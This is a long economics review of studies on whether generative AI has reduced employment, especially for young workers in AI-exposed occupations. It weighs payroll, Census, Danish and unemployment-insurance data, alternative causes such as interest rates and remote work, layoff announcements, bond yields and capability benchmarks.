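Brynjolfsson and his co-authors at Stanford's Digital Economy Lab use records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of firms that together employ 3.5 to 5 million people, from January 2021 to June 2026. Total employment at these firms rose by about 6 percent after ChatGPT's release, and by about 4 percent in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of widespread job loss. Firms hired fewer young people into exposed jobs but did not become more likely to lose or dismiss those already in them. Base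 pay hardly changed.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now updates these results every month. Its first release, *AI Economic Indicators* (2026), reports that since ChatGPT came out, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds had shrunk by 3.8 percent a year in the most exposed occupations and grown by 2.0 percent a year in the least exposed. Workers of that age held 7.4 percent of the jobs in the sample, and a little over half of them worked in the two most exposed fifths of occupations. A shortfall of 21 jobs per 100 among young workers in those occupations comes to about 0.9 percent of all jobs in the sample, so it barely shows in total employment.

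Successive versions of the study have put the decline at 13, 16 and 19 percent, but these numbers are not a trend, because the first two came from a stricter method. That method compares young people in exposed and less exposed jobs at the same firm, so a firm that freezes all its hiring does not distort the result. Using this method, the November 2025 version, also called *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (2025), reported a decline of 15 log points (roughly percentage points) for the most exposed fifth.

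In August 2026 the researchers improved how they match workers to occupations, and the stricter estimate became less stable. Under the first version's sample rules, the decline for the most exposed fifth is now 5.3 log points, compared with 11.7 originally, and is no longer statistically significant. For the second most exposed fifth it is 12.8, slightly larger than before. The researchers now lead with the simple comparison because it requires no modelling choices. On that measure the gap widened from 15 percent in July 2025 to 19 percent in June 2026. In their summary of the revision, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), they accept that the sensitivity of the stricter estimates raises legitimate questions about how much AI has caused.

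The gap also looks smaller in national data. In the American Community Survey, a large government survey of households, young people's employment grew 2.2 points less in the most exposed fifth than in the least exposed between 2022 and 2024, compared with 13.2 points less in the payroll sample. The survey difference could easily be chance. The two sources are close for professional services, information and finance, where the gap exceeds 20 points in both. They differ most in education, health care and public administration, where exposed jobs for young people grew much faster in the survey. A change in how the Census Bureau weights the survey explains part of this. The payroll figures probably describe office employers well but exaggerate the gap for the country as a whole.

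### Census records and Danish workplaces

Government records show a similar decline. Tucker's *You're (not) Hired* (2026), a working paper from the US Census Bureau, uses records that link employees to employers and compares industries within states. In the fifth of industries most exposed to AI, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by 12 percent in the ten quarters after ChatGPT's release, mainly because hiring fell. Their employment held steady in less exposed industries.

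Tucker found that hiring dropped immediately, which is hard to attribute to AI. Workers were still spending little of their time on generative AI in late 2024, so it can have replaced very little work in early 2023. Either employers cut hiring because of what they expected AI to do, or something else happened at about the same time. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in February 2026 that their firm-adjusted decline becomes statistically visible only in 2024, which fits the spread of AI better.

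The recovery in Tucker's hiring rates in early 2025 is also less encouraging than it sounds, because Tucker attributes it to a fall in the number of young workers employed. If an industry with 100 young workers hires 20 a year, its hiring rate is 20 percent. If it shrinks to 88 young workers and hires 17.6, the rate is again 20 percent, although there are fewer openings.

These studies measure which jobs AI could affect but have no information on which employers use it. Data from Denmark cover both. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024, in eleven occupations exposed to AI, such as software development, customer support and teaching, and linked the answers to government records of pay and hours. They compared workers who used chatbots with similar workers who did not, before and after November 2022.

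Chatbot users earned 4 to 9 percent more than other workers, but they had already earned more before chatbots existed, much like the computer users of the 1980s. After allowing for this, Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect on earnings or recorded hours and ruled out average effects larger than 2 percent. An earlier version of their paper, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), had ruled out effects above 1 percent.

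Denmark has had the same decline in young people's employment in several exposed occupations. The decline was no greater at workplaces that encouraged staff to use chatbots, including those that also supplied the software and training. Humlum and Vestergaard rule out a fall of more than about a third of a percentage point in young workers' share of jobs at those workplaces. About 43 percent of workplaces encouraged chatbot use, so AI adoption could have lowered the overall share by at most 0.43 × 0.33, or 0.14 points. The share fell by about 0.6 points, so AI adoption explains less than a quarter of the decline.

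This is the best evidence against the AI explanation, but the bound covers only one way AI could affect hiring. An employer that stops hiring juniors because it expects AI to do their work soon may not yet have given its staff a chatbot. That employer would then be in the comparison group, and its lower junior hiring would shrink the difference between the two groups. The records also end in December 2024, when AI systems mostly answered questions and had only begun to carry out long tasks by themselves.

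Studies of individual American firms have produced conflicting results. Seyed Mahdi Hosseini Maasoum and Guy Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI, compared with firms that did not. The payments company Ramp and the data firm Revelio Labs studied more than 21,000 firms and found that those spending most on AI increased their entry-level staff by 12 percent in the two years after adopting it. Humlum cited this result to NPR as a reason to doubt that AI is replacing beginners. But it is weak evidence, because fast-growing firms tend to spend more on everything, including software and junior staff.

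### Did the trouble start before ChatGPT?

If AI caused the decline, jobs exposed to AI should not have started to deteriorate before employers had useful AI. *AI-exposed jobs deteriorated before ChatGPT* (Frank, Javadian Sabet and colleagues, 2026) tests this with monthly unemployment insurance records from January 2015 to October 2025. It makes a rough estimate of the probability of being on unemployment benefits in each broad occupation by dividing the number of claimants by the number of people employed.

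This risk is normally 20 to 80 percent lower in exposed occupations, such as computing, than in unexposed ones, such as construction. The gap began to shrink sharply in early 2022, months before ChatGPT's release, and disappeared in some quarters from 2023 to 2025. In the most exposed groups, the risk rose during 2022 and then levelled off after the release, when an AI effect should have been growing.

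Frank and his co-authors then estimated an equation that, in outline, looks like this:

unemployment risk = usual level + a × exposure × interest rate + b × exposure × (1 after ChatGPT's release, 0 before)

Without the interest-rate term, b is large and highly significant, so exposed workers seem to have suffered after ChatGPT's release. Once the term is included, b is no longer significant and adds almost nothing to the equation's accuracy. The Federal Reserve began raising rates in March 2022, eight months before the release, so an economist who leaves out interest rates will credit AI with an effect that higher rates could have produced.

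The equation cannot separate the effect of AI from that of interest rates, because rates rose over the same months in which chatbots spread, and there has been only one such episode. The comparison also starts in early 2022, when unemployment was at a low point, and the risk has since returned only to about its pre-pandemic level. The records leave out most people looking for their first job, because they have no previous job that would entitle them to benefits. A firm that keeps its staff but stops recruiting graduates adds nobody to these figures.

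Frank and colleagues analysed more than ten million LinkedIn profiles and found that graduates from 2021 onwards entered jobs highly exposed to AI at lower rates than earlier classes. The gaps opened months or even a year before ChatGPT's release. After the release, graduates whose courses covered more of the skills that language models can help with had shorter job searches. That is hard to explain if AI had made those skills worthless, though employers may want people who can check and direct the AI's work.

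Brynjolfsson and his co-authors accept that there was an earlier trend and try to measure it. In their data, employment of young people in the most exposed occupations rose by about 13 points relative to the least exposed during the pandemic, peaked in mid-2020 and has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of the fall undid the pandemic boom, returning relative employment to roughly its 2018 and 2019 level by November 2022. The other 17 points came afterwards.

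Both findings can be true. Frank's group measured mainly people who had lost jobs, whose position stopped getting worse after 2022. The payroll data also reflect the jobs that young people never got, and the gap in those data was still widening in mid-2026. Large language models cannot have caused a deterioration that began in early 2022, so there was at least one other cause. Frank and colleagues also point out that AI has improved continuously, with no jump when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. The lack of a break in the data then is evidence against treating that month as a dividing line, but much weaker evidence against an effect that grew later.

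### The other suspects

Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tested several rival explanations by adding information about each occupation to their comparison. If interest rates were responsible, for example, the gap between exposed and unexposed jobs would shrink when they compared only occupations equally sensitive to interest rates. The table shows the gap for 22-to-25-year-olds at firms they could follow back to 2018.

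| What the comparison allows for | Gap between most and least exposed fifths, in percentage points | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | −17.9 | 3.6 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | 4.1 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | 4.6 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 | 5.3 |
| All three | −8.0 | 5.7 |

**Interest rates** hardly matter in this test. Construction, the textbook example of an industry hurt by expensive borrowing, has little exposure to AI. But the measure of sensitivity to interest rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it could miss the effect of higher rates on software companies, which had relied on cheap money from investors. Tucker estimates that monetary policy may explain up to a quarter of the decline in young people's employment through mid-2025. Interest rates peaked long before mid-2026, but the gap kept widening.

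Pandemic over-hiring is a more plausible explanation for the early part of the decline. A firm that recruited two years' worth of juniors in 2021 needs few in 2022 or 2023, so employment can fall below its old level for a while. It is less clear why the correction would still be deepening three and a half years later.

Remote work is the explanation with the strongest support among economists who doubt that AI is responsible. David Deming of Harvard told NPR that junior hiring started to decline about six months before ChatGPT's release, and that firms hesitate to hire beginners they would have to train remotely. In a June 2026 blog post quoted by IntuitionLabs, economists at the New York Fed calculated that remote work can explain 64 percent of the increase in unemployment among young graduates.

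Peter John Lambert and Yannick Schindler also found, using online career profiles and job advertisements, that the link between AI exposure and falling junior hiring disappears once they allow for remote work. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors ran the same equation on payroll records and found that the effect of AI exposure grew when they allowed for remote work, and that remote work itself no longer reduced junior hiring. One difference is that Lambert and Schindler identified juniors by job level, while the payroll study used age. Until someone explains the conflict, neither result deserves much confidence. Jobs such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk help separate the two effects, because people can rarely do them from home but AI could do much of the work. Among jobs that people can rarely do from home, young people's employment has also grown more slowly in those more exposed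 to AI.

A change in tax law could have hurt software jobs in particular. Until 2022 an American company could deduct the whole cost of developing software in the year it spent the money. From 2022 it had to spread the deduction over several years. A company with $1 million of revenue and $1 million of programmers' salaries had no taxable profit under the old rule, but under the new one it owed tax on most of its revenue in the first year. In 2025 Congress restored the immediate deduction for research done in the United States.

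Some programmers may well have lost their jobs because of the tax change, but it cannot explain the whole pattern. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues left out all computer occupations, their estimate hardly changed, and leaving out technology firms reduced it only slightly. The gap has also kept widening since the deduction returned, though companies may take a year or two to respond to its return.

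Allowing for the share of graduates in each occupation shrinks the gap most, by half. At firms followed only since 2021, the gap falls from 19 to 6 points and is no longer statistically significant. Perhaps something other than AI has hurt young graduates, such as the schooling they missed in the pandemic. Or perhaps the adjustment removes part of AI's effect, because language models are best at the textbook knowledge that graduates bring to a first job. No occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35 percent graduates, so the data contain few cases that could show which explanation is right.

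### The same pattern in earlier recessions

Another test is to look for the pattern in years when AI could not have caused it. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) applies today's exposure scores to Census records from the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09 and the years just after them. It uses a triple difference, which takes the gap between exposed and other industries for young workers and subtracts the same gap for older workers.

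In the recent period, employment of 22-to-24-year-olds fell by about 14 log points in exposed industries and rose by about 8 in others, a gap of 22.5. The implied gap for people aged 35 to 44 was 4.7. The gap was therefore 17.8 log points wider for the younger group, compared with 16.8 after the 2001 recession and 19.3 after the 2008–09 recession.

Young people in office industries have therefore fallen behind by about this much twice before, and chatbots were not the cause. That considerably weakens the argument that only AI could hurt the young and spare the experienced. The recent episode differs in two ways. First, there has been no recession since 2020, and the gap is larger than in most of the calm periods Meng and Chen examined. Second, exposed industries also cut older workers in the earlier episodes, whereas this time older workers' employment there seems to have held up or grown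 a little.

A general slowdown in hiring could produce much of the fall in young workers' employment relative to older workers'. Suppose firms usually hire 40 young people a year for every 100 they employ, and 10 older people for every 100. If they cut all hiring by a tenth, they hire 4 fewer young people per 100 but only 1 fewer older person. The number of young employees then falls faster, even though no firm has chosen to replace juniors. Consistent with this explanation, Meng and Chen found that lower hiring reduced young people's relative employment in exposed industries, but that young people's hiring rates had not fallen by a larger proportion than older workers' rates.

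The same records can also give different answers about whether firms are hiring less or losing more people, depending on who is counted. Suppose a firm hires ten people in a quarter, four of whom leave before it ends, and also loses eight of its existing staff. A count of everyone gives 10 hires and 12 departures. A count of only those employed at the start or end of the quarter gives 6 hires and 8 departures. Employment falls by two either way. If the firm later stops using very short contracts, the first method shows a sharp drop in hiring and the second shows no change. Meng and Chen conclude that studies using different definitions can disagree about hiring without disagreeing about employment.

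The estimated triple difference was smaller, at 12.7 log points, in the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the unemployment rate. It shrank to 2.0 and was no longer significant when every occupation in every state had equal weight.

### What a finding of no effect can rule out

Several studies, including a series of reports from the Budget Lab at Yale, have found no clear link between AI exposure and total employment. These findings are informative only if the studies could have detected an effect of plausible size. *How Much Labour Displacement Do the Null Results on Generative AI Rule Out?* (Meng and Chen, 2026) calculates how large a job loss would still be consistent with these results.

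Their yardstick is an extreme case in which employers turn every minute that AI saves into job cuts. Between late 2024 and mid-2026 Americans used generative AI in 4.1 to 6.3 percent of their working hours and reported saving 1.4 to 2.2 percent of them. Each hour of AI use therefore saved a little over a third of an hour:

largest plausible job loss = 0.36 × share of working time spent using AI

If employers turned all the time AI saved into job cuts, employment would be about 3.6 percent lower in an occupation where people use AI for a tenth of their working time. Meng and Chen re-estimated the Budget Lab's comparison with survey data and found that its margin of error extends to 0.39, or a loss of 3.9 percent in such an occupation. For a second comparison, based on a study by Bharat Chandar, the margin extends to 0.45, while turning all the saved time into job cuts would give 0.35. Neither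 result can rule out job cuts on that scale.

That would still be a modest loss, about 2 percent of jobs across the whole economy, or roughly three million, spread over several years. A much larger loss would probably have shown up in these studies. Meng and Chen calculate that a third comparison, covering 686 occupations, could exclude the extreme case only if its standard error shrank by 51 to 64 percent. That would take roughly four to eight times as much data.

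The calculation assumes that people in more exposed occupations use AI in proportion to their exposure, which nobody has confirmed for individual occupations. If use rises with exposure more than about 10 percent more steeply than assumed, the first comparison does rule out the extreme case. Meng and Chen also chose some of their settings after seeing the results. Their main point still holds, because 0.39 and 0.36 are too close for the studies to have disproved anything.

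By the same numbers, the effect of AI could be large enough to explain the gap for young workers. Take a firm with 1,000 people in exposed jobs, 74 of them aged 22 to 25. If AI saves 2 percent of all working time, the firm needs 20 fewer people. If it cuts all 20 jobs by not replacing juniors who leave or are promoted, the young group shrinks from 74 to 54, or by 27 percent, and nobody loses a job. A firm that hires more as it becomes more productive would not make these cuts, so the example shows only that AI could explain the gap.

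### Which jobs count as exposed?

All these results depend on the exposure scores, and researchers have produced many. Ogut and Yin (2026), in *Partial Identification with Multiple Nonlinear Measurements of a Latent Regressor*, applied six to the same American Community Survey data, with 8.88 million records from 2015 to 2024. The estimated effect on employment after 2022 differed by a factor of eleven between scores, and it changed sign with a score that Michael Webb built from the wording of AI patents.

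The patent score is the outlier because, as Ogut and Yin found, it measures something different from the other five scores, four of which rate how well language models could do each task. Combining those five, they get a clear negative estimate with little remaining variation in its size. They do not treat this estimate as the effect of AI, because exposed and unexposed occupations had already diverged during the pandemic.

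Other researchers also find that the choice among similar scores affects the size of the result more than its direction. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors tried five alternatives, and with each one young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 10 to 13 percent. Frank and colleagues found an early rise in unemployment risk with several scores. This agreement gives some confidence in the ranking of occupations, but it doesn't show that AI is the cause. Every score picks out roughly the same office jobs, so anything else that hurt those jobs would produce a similar result with all of them.

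A score based on how people actually use AI can do better. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, publishes the share of conversations that relate to each occupation and separates those where Claude does the task for the user (automation) from those where they work on it together (augmentation). Brynjolfsson and his co-authors found that young people's employment fell by about 10 percent for each standard deviation of automation, and did not fall with augmentation. For people over 40, automation made almost no difference and augmentation went with slightly higher employment.

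Interest rates and remote work would not obviously cause this pattern, so it is the most specific evidence for AI in any of these studies, though it is limited to users of one company's product. Meng and Chen found a difference in the same direction in survey data, but it was imprecise and sensitive to earlier trends. Young people's employment in the most exposed jobs also fell most, by about 19 percent, in the states where people use Claude most. This comparison is weaker because those states may also have more technology companies.

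### How much of the gap is AI's?

Employment of young Americans in jobs exposed to AI has fallen behind, mostly because of slow hiring. Payroll and government records both show this, although the size of the gap ranges from a couple of percentage points in one national survey to 19 percent at ADP's clients. The decline was under way by early 2022, so generative AI did not start it, and earlier recessions show that young workers in these industries are vulnerable to any slowdown in hiring. The studies of the first two years after ChatGPT's release therefore give little reason to blame AI for much of the decline in that period.

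AI is most likely to have contributed to the later widening, in 2025 and 2026, when people were using it more and interest rates were well below their peak. Even for that period, the evidence is circumstantial, and most of it comes from one set of payroll records. Brynjolfsson told NPR that AI is part of the explanation but not all of it, which is reasonable if that part is small. People also blamed machines for slow hiring in 1963 and 2010, and stopped when hiring recovered.

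A recovery would help identify the cause this time too, because a cyclical gap should close as firms start recruiting again. Humlum and Vestergaard could also extend their Danish comparison through 2026 to test whether newer AI systems have changed the result. The United States lacks a record of which employers use AI, measured before they decide whom to hire and linked to the age and occupation of the people they hire. ADP's records include ages and occupations, but the firms are anonymous, so nobody can yet add data on their AI use.

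## Which data could show an AI-driven change early, and what could tie it to AI?

Economists can get data on jobs and on AI use quickly, but the two rarely cover the same employers. A payroll company can see whom its clients hire but not which clients use AI, while an AI company can see what people ask its chatbot to do but not whether their employers have stopped hiring. The table compares the main sources.

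| Source | Delay | Coverage | Known error | Link to AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll records | One to two months | Several million people at one company's clients | One estimate halved when researchers re-matched workers to occupations | None, so researchers add exposure scores |
| Official job surveys | About a week | Whole country | A yearly correction of about half a percent of all jobs in early 2026 | None, so researchers add exposure scores |
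| Census survey of businesses | Under a month | 1.2 million firms, of which 10 to 15 percent reply | New wording raised AI use from 10 to 17 percent | Direct, but not how much firms use it |
| AI companies' usage logs | Whenever the company publishes | One company's users | Unknown | Direct, but not which employer |
| Company statements on layoffs | Days | Announced cuts only | A sixteenfold rise in one month | The company's own explanation |
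| Long-term interest rates | None | All investors in bonds | Economists dispute whether AI should raise or lower them | Investors' beliefs |

### Counting jobs

Employers added 165,000 jobs in October and unemployment was 4.1 percent, according to official figures released on 6 November (Blake 2026, *List of companies laying off employees in December*). The job count comes from a survey of employers, and the unemployment rate from the Current Population Survey of more than 65,000 households.

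In *Measuring the Economic Effects of AI*, an essay for the Economic Innovation Group, Goldschlag judges the household survey unsuitable for studying groups such as programmers aged 22 to 25, because it reaches too few of them. If the survey reached 65,000 workers and one in 500 was a young programmer, it would include 130 of them. If a tenth of those jobs disappeared, the count would fall by about 13, to 117, but chance alone typically moves a count of that size by about 11.

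Survey response rates have also fallen. *Position* (Lee, 2026), a conference paper on predicting AI's effects on work, lists this as one of the obstacles. About nine in ten households answered the Current Population Survey in the early 2010s, but fewer than seven in ten did by 2025. The smaller sample increases sampling error by only about 15 percent. A worse problem is that people who stop answering may differ from those who continue. Statisticians can correct for a shortage of young respondents by giving more weight to those who reply, but they can't correct for a shortage of young respondents who are out of work, because nobody knows how many young people are out of work.

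The employer survey can miscount jobs, so once a year the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects it against tax records that cover nearly every job. The benchmark revision in early 2026 removed close to 900,000 jobs, or about half a percent, from the count for March 2025. If AI eliminated half a percent of American jobs in a year, the loss would be no larger than that error.

Payroll records avoid the problem of small samples. ADP's cover several million people, enough to compare young workers in jobs more and less exposed to AI. In June 2026, the Stanford Digital Economy Lab announced three related efforts to track AI's economic effects, which include monthly updates of this comparison. But ADP's clients don't represent American employers as a whole, and the study's fixed set of firms leaves out start-ups, where Goldschlag expects the most radical changes in how people and AI divide work.

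The government holds better records but has not linked them. Its Quarterly Workforce Indicators use millions of unemployment insurance records to show hires and departures by age and industry, but they are published about three quarters late and do not include occupations. Goldschlag suggests taking occupations from income tax returns or from states, since Washington state already requires employers to report them. The Census Bureau could then add firms' answers about their use of AI. A separate national directory of new hires could shorten the delay, because employers must report each hire to it within 20 days.

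These steps would create most of the missing record linking employers' use of AI to their hiring. The information already exists, but agencies would need permission to share it, and states would have to code occupations the same way.

### Who uses AI, and how much?

Estimates of the share of American businesses using AI in 2025 run from 9 to 78 percent, according to Goldschlag. Much of the range comes from the wording of the surveys. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked firms whether they used AI to produce goods and services. It then asked about use in any business function, and the share saying yes rose from 10 to 17 percent. In February 2026 that share was 18 percent, while the payments company Ramp found that 48 percent of the customers it tracks paid for AI services. The 78 percent comes from Yotzov's survey of executives, which counted robots and self-driving vehicles as well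 as chatbots.

Goldschlag lists seven difficulties in measuring AI's effects. Definitions vary, workers may not notice AI inside ordinary software, and some firms use it constantly while others try it once a month. The technology also changes faster than the questionnaires. The longer a firm uses AI, the harder it becomes to separate AI's effect from the effects of the firm's other changes. Survey questions can go to the wrong person, since a worker seldom knows why the company stopped hiring. Finally, even a perfect measure of use would not show what AI had caused.

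If firms gradually lose track of AI's effect, their survey answers are most useful now. In the Census surveys, more than 95 percent of firms said AI had not changed how many people they employed, and the rest were split about evenly between increases and decreases. But most firms are small, so this is weak evidence about the large companies that employ much of the workforce.

AI companies' logs record what people do with the technology. Anthropic's first Economic Index, in 2025, found that in 36 percent of occupations, people used the company's chatbot for at least a quarter of the job's tasks. Anthropic sorts conversations by subject, so a student asking about bookkeeping can be mistaken for a bookkeeper. It can also stop publishing the index at any time. Goldschlag proposes that AI companies give government agencies information about their business customers, which the agencies could match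 to employment records under the agencies' own privacy rules.

### Why a rising share can mislead

Many indicators of AI activity are ratios, and their publishers often withhold the two counts behind them. Bertamini, Arsenio and colleagues (2026), in *Do AI Activity Indices Really Measure AI Activity?*, examined the most quoted one for jobs. OECD.AI, a data service of the OECD, publishes it from LinkedIn records:

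index = growth in hiring of people with AI skills − growth in all hiring

If AI hiring grows by 10 percent and all hiring is flat, the index is 10. If AI hiring is flat and all hiring falls by 10 percent, the index is also 10. Employment is probably falling in the second case, so an economist would find that a high index goes with job losses even if AI had replaced nobody. In outline:

measured link between index and jobs = effect of the business cycle + jobs displaced by AI + shocks that hit AI hiring and employment together

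More data of the same kind cannot separate the three terms. If OECD.AI published total hiring, economists could remove the first term but not the last.

The paper, from October 2026, then tests the index on 24 to 27 European countries. Employment grew about 0.5 points more slowly where the index was one standard deviation higher. But two or three countries accounted for most of this, and in the data reaching 2025 the link vanished when the researchers left out 2021, the year of a break in the European labour survey. The smallest effect they could reliably have detected was 1.8 to 4.5 times as large as the one they found, so a finding of no effect would also have been weak evidence. Their two downloads of the index, taken at different times, had opposite signs in at least 81 of 208 cases.

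Rankings of AI models can mislead in the same way. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers, the share of contests that included Anthropic's Claude models fell from 34.6 to 16.4 percent in the summer of 2024 because new models took up more of the contests. Claude's win rate against the same opponents did not change.

### When companies blame AI

Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps dismissed workers find new jobs, counts the job cuts that American employers announce and records the reasons they give. Employers announced 75,321 cuts in November 2026 (Blumenfeld, *Challenger Report*, 2026). They attributed 20,992 of them to AI, more than 16 times as many as in October, according to a summary on the Chinese financial site CFi.CN, *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), which puts the total for the year so far at 142,393.

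The share of announced job cuts blamed on AI rose from about 5 percent in the first eleven months of 2025 to 21 percent in the same months of 2026. It rose partly because the number of cuts blamed on AI increased 2.6-fold and partly because total cuts fell 41 percent. Both counts are public, so anyone can separate the two effects.

The monthly counts of job cuts that companies blame on AI are too erratic to track how much employers use it. *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (Human Resources Director, 2026) reports that companies had blamed AI for 112,713 cuts by the end of July, or about 16,000 a month. By subtraction, they blamed it for fewer than 9,000 in August, September and October together. Employers' use of AI cannot have collapsed in August and multiplied in November, so a few large announcements probably drive the count. In November the consumer goods company Procter & Gamble said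 it would cut its product-supply workforce by 20 to 30 percent by 2030, partly through automation. That plan probably accounts for much of the month's 16,807 cuts in consumer products, though the jobs will go over several years, if at all.

Companies also choose which reason to give for job cuts. Crediting AI lets a chief executive present cuts as progress and avoid the questions about the business that blaming weak sales would invite. A company that dismisses staff to pay for data centres can honestly cite AI, even though AI hasn't taken over their work. But customers and politicians may punish a company for replacing people, so some employers have a reason not to mention AI. The count of job cuts attributed to AI could therefore be too high or too low.

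Human Resources Director, a trade publication, suggests checking whether a company can name the work that AI will change. If it cannot, its plan looks much like ordinary cost cutting. The publication also quotes Elena Magrini of Lightcast, a labour-market data firm, who sees no sign of mass replacement in the job figures. Layoff totals are consistent with her view. American employers normally lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people a month, and even if every company told the truth about its reasons in November, AI accounted for little more than 1 percent of that number.

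*Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs compared 208,000 job cuts blamed on AI with 319,000 new construction jobs building data centres. The difference is not AI's net effect on jobs, because the first number counts announced cuts, many of the construction jobs will end with the building work, and neither number includes people whom companies never hired.

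### Do bond markets expect much faster growth?

Investors might reveal that they expect an AI boom years before any statistic could show one. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that long-term real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise sharply. People who expect to be much richer save less and borrow more. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. A standard formula combines the two:

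real interest rate = impatience + s × growth in consumption + yearly risk of extinction

Here, s measures how quickly the value people place on extra consumption falls as they grow richer. If impatience is 1 percent, s is 1 and consumption grows by 2 percent a year, the real rate is 3 percent. Chow and his co-authors call AI transformative if it pushes growth above 30 percent a year. If investors expected 20 more years of 2 percent growth and then ten years of 30 percent, average growth would be about 11 percent and the 30-year real rate about 12 percent.

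They support the theory with inflation-linked bonds from four countries and inflation forecasts for 89, and find that higher expected growth raises long-term real interest rates. In an earlier online essay, Chow and colleagues noted that 30- to 50-year real rates were low. They argued that either investors did not expect transformative AI in that time or the market was badly wrong. In the March 2026 Mercatus Center podcast *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI*, Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not reflected in interest rates.

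In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) studied American government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which four leading AI companies released major models. Yields fell, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. The falls came mostly around releases after which users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected general AI sooner. Dropping any one, two or three releases did not remove the pattern.

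Andrews and Farboodi set s at 2 and attribute a fall of 0.098 points to an average release. Taken literally, the formula then implies, oddly, that investors came to expect consumption to grow 0.049 points a year more slowly. Investors might instead have thought an extreme outcome, such as extinction or limitless abundance, slightly less likely.

Bond yields can be read in other ways. In a model by Caleb Maresca of New York University, growth rises from 2 to 11 percent while the safe interest rate falls to near zero, according to the abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026). In such an economy the gains can go to people who own shares, while those who buy safe bonds expect to consume less. Andrews and Farboodi also cite a follow-up to their work, *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), in which yields fell around releases of closed models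 and rose around releases of open models, which anyone could download.

Investors clearly react to news about AI, but nobody can yet say whether an AI boom would raise or lower interest rates. Bond yields cannot serve as an early warning until economists agree on that.

Share prices are even harder to interpret because, as Chow and his co-authors explain, faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them. A simple formula values a share by dividing next year's dividend by the return investors require minus the growth rate of dividends. With a dividend of $2, a required return of 6 percent and growth of 2 percent, a share is worth 2 ÷ 0.04, or $50. If AI raised both the required return and the growth rate by 2 percentage points, the share would still be worth $50.

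### From ability to economic effect

AI's measured ability should change before any jobs figure does. In *The AI Buildout and the Economy*, a July 2026 note, Soto, Thieu and Allen of the Federal Reserve staff first track AI's abilities and costs, then firms' investment and adoption, and finally productivity and jobs. For ability, they use estimates from the research group METR of the longest software tasks, measured in hours of an expert's time, that a model can complete in half its attempts. That length has been doubling every several months. Soto, Thieu and Allen concluded that the economy was still building AI capacity rather than losing jobs on a broad scale.

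The Remote Labor Index is closer to ordinary paid work. It measures how often AI agents' work on real freelance projects is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5 percent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for its model Claude Fable 5.2.

A sixteenfold rise in an AI's success rate need not make it sixteen times as useful. Suppose a project takes a person ten hours, the AI's attempt costs almost nothing, and somebody needs one hour to check it. If the AI succeeds 2.5 percent of the time, the employer spends one hour checking and on average 9.75 hours redoing failures, for a total of 10.75 hours, which is longer than doing the project without AI. If it succeeds 41.3 percent of the time, the total falls to about 6.9 hours, a saving of almost a third. AI saves time in this example only once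 its success rate passes 10 percent, so an economist watching only the jobs figures would see no effect for a while and then a fairly sudden one.

Employers then have to adopt it. If AI saves 31 percent of the time on a suitable project, and 18 percent of employers use it for a fifth of such work, the total saving is 0.31 × 0.18 × 0.2, or about 1 percent. Soto and colleagues add that connecting AI to a firm's own systems is often expensive, and that speeding up a task does not help if the next step is as slow as before. For example, a programmer who writes code twice as fast still has to wait for somebody to approve it.

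Soto and colleagues would treat a widening gap in productivity growth between industries with high and low AI exposure as early evidence of an economic effect. Productivity already grows faster in the exposed industries, but the trends have been fairly steady. This indicator can mislead because statisticians often infer the output of services from revenue. If an accounting firm uses AI to halve its prices, its output can appear to fall. Diane Coyle and John Poquiz, who study economic measurement in Britain, also argue that AI's effects will be hard to capture in the national accounts and that statisticians need further indicators alongside them.

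### Testing one fall in clerical jobs

If American clerical employment fell by 6 percent in 2028, after falling by 2 percent a year for a decade, something would probably have changed. But a recession, companies moving office work abroad, or AI could each explain the faster decline.

If AI is causing a fall in clerical jobs, the fall should follow employers' use of AI, not the release of a famous model. For example, if insurers gave their clerks AI agents in early 2027 and hospitals did so a year later, clerical jobs should fall first at insurers and later at hospitals. If both start falling in the same month, a common cause such as higher interest rates is more likely. Employers may cut hiring shortly before they adopt AI because they expect it to do the work, so an early start would rule out AI as the cause only if the fall began long before adoption, for example two years.

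Employers whose clerks use AI more should also lose more clerical jobs than others in the same industry. The table gives invented figures for such a comparison.

| Employers' use of AI | Share of clerical jobs, percent | Change in clerical jobs, percent |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40 | −3 |
| Light | 40 | −6 |
| Heavy | 20 | −12 |
| All employers | 100 | −6 |

If the employers without AI show what would have happened anyway, AI caused 3 of the 6 points. That estimate could be too high or too low. A struggling company may adopt AI because it already has to cut costs, which makes AI look more harmful than it is. Lee notes that labour shortages can also push firms towards AI, so the job market affects adoption as well as being affected by it. If heavy users win customers from firms without AI, AI also caused some of the 3 percent loss at those firms. Economists would get a better estimate from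 employers who did not choose when to adopt AI, such as firms whose software supplier added an AI assistant to a product they already used.

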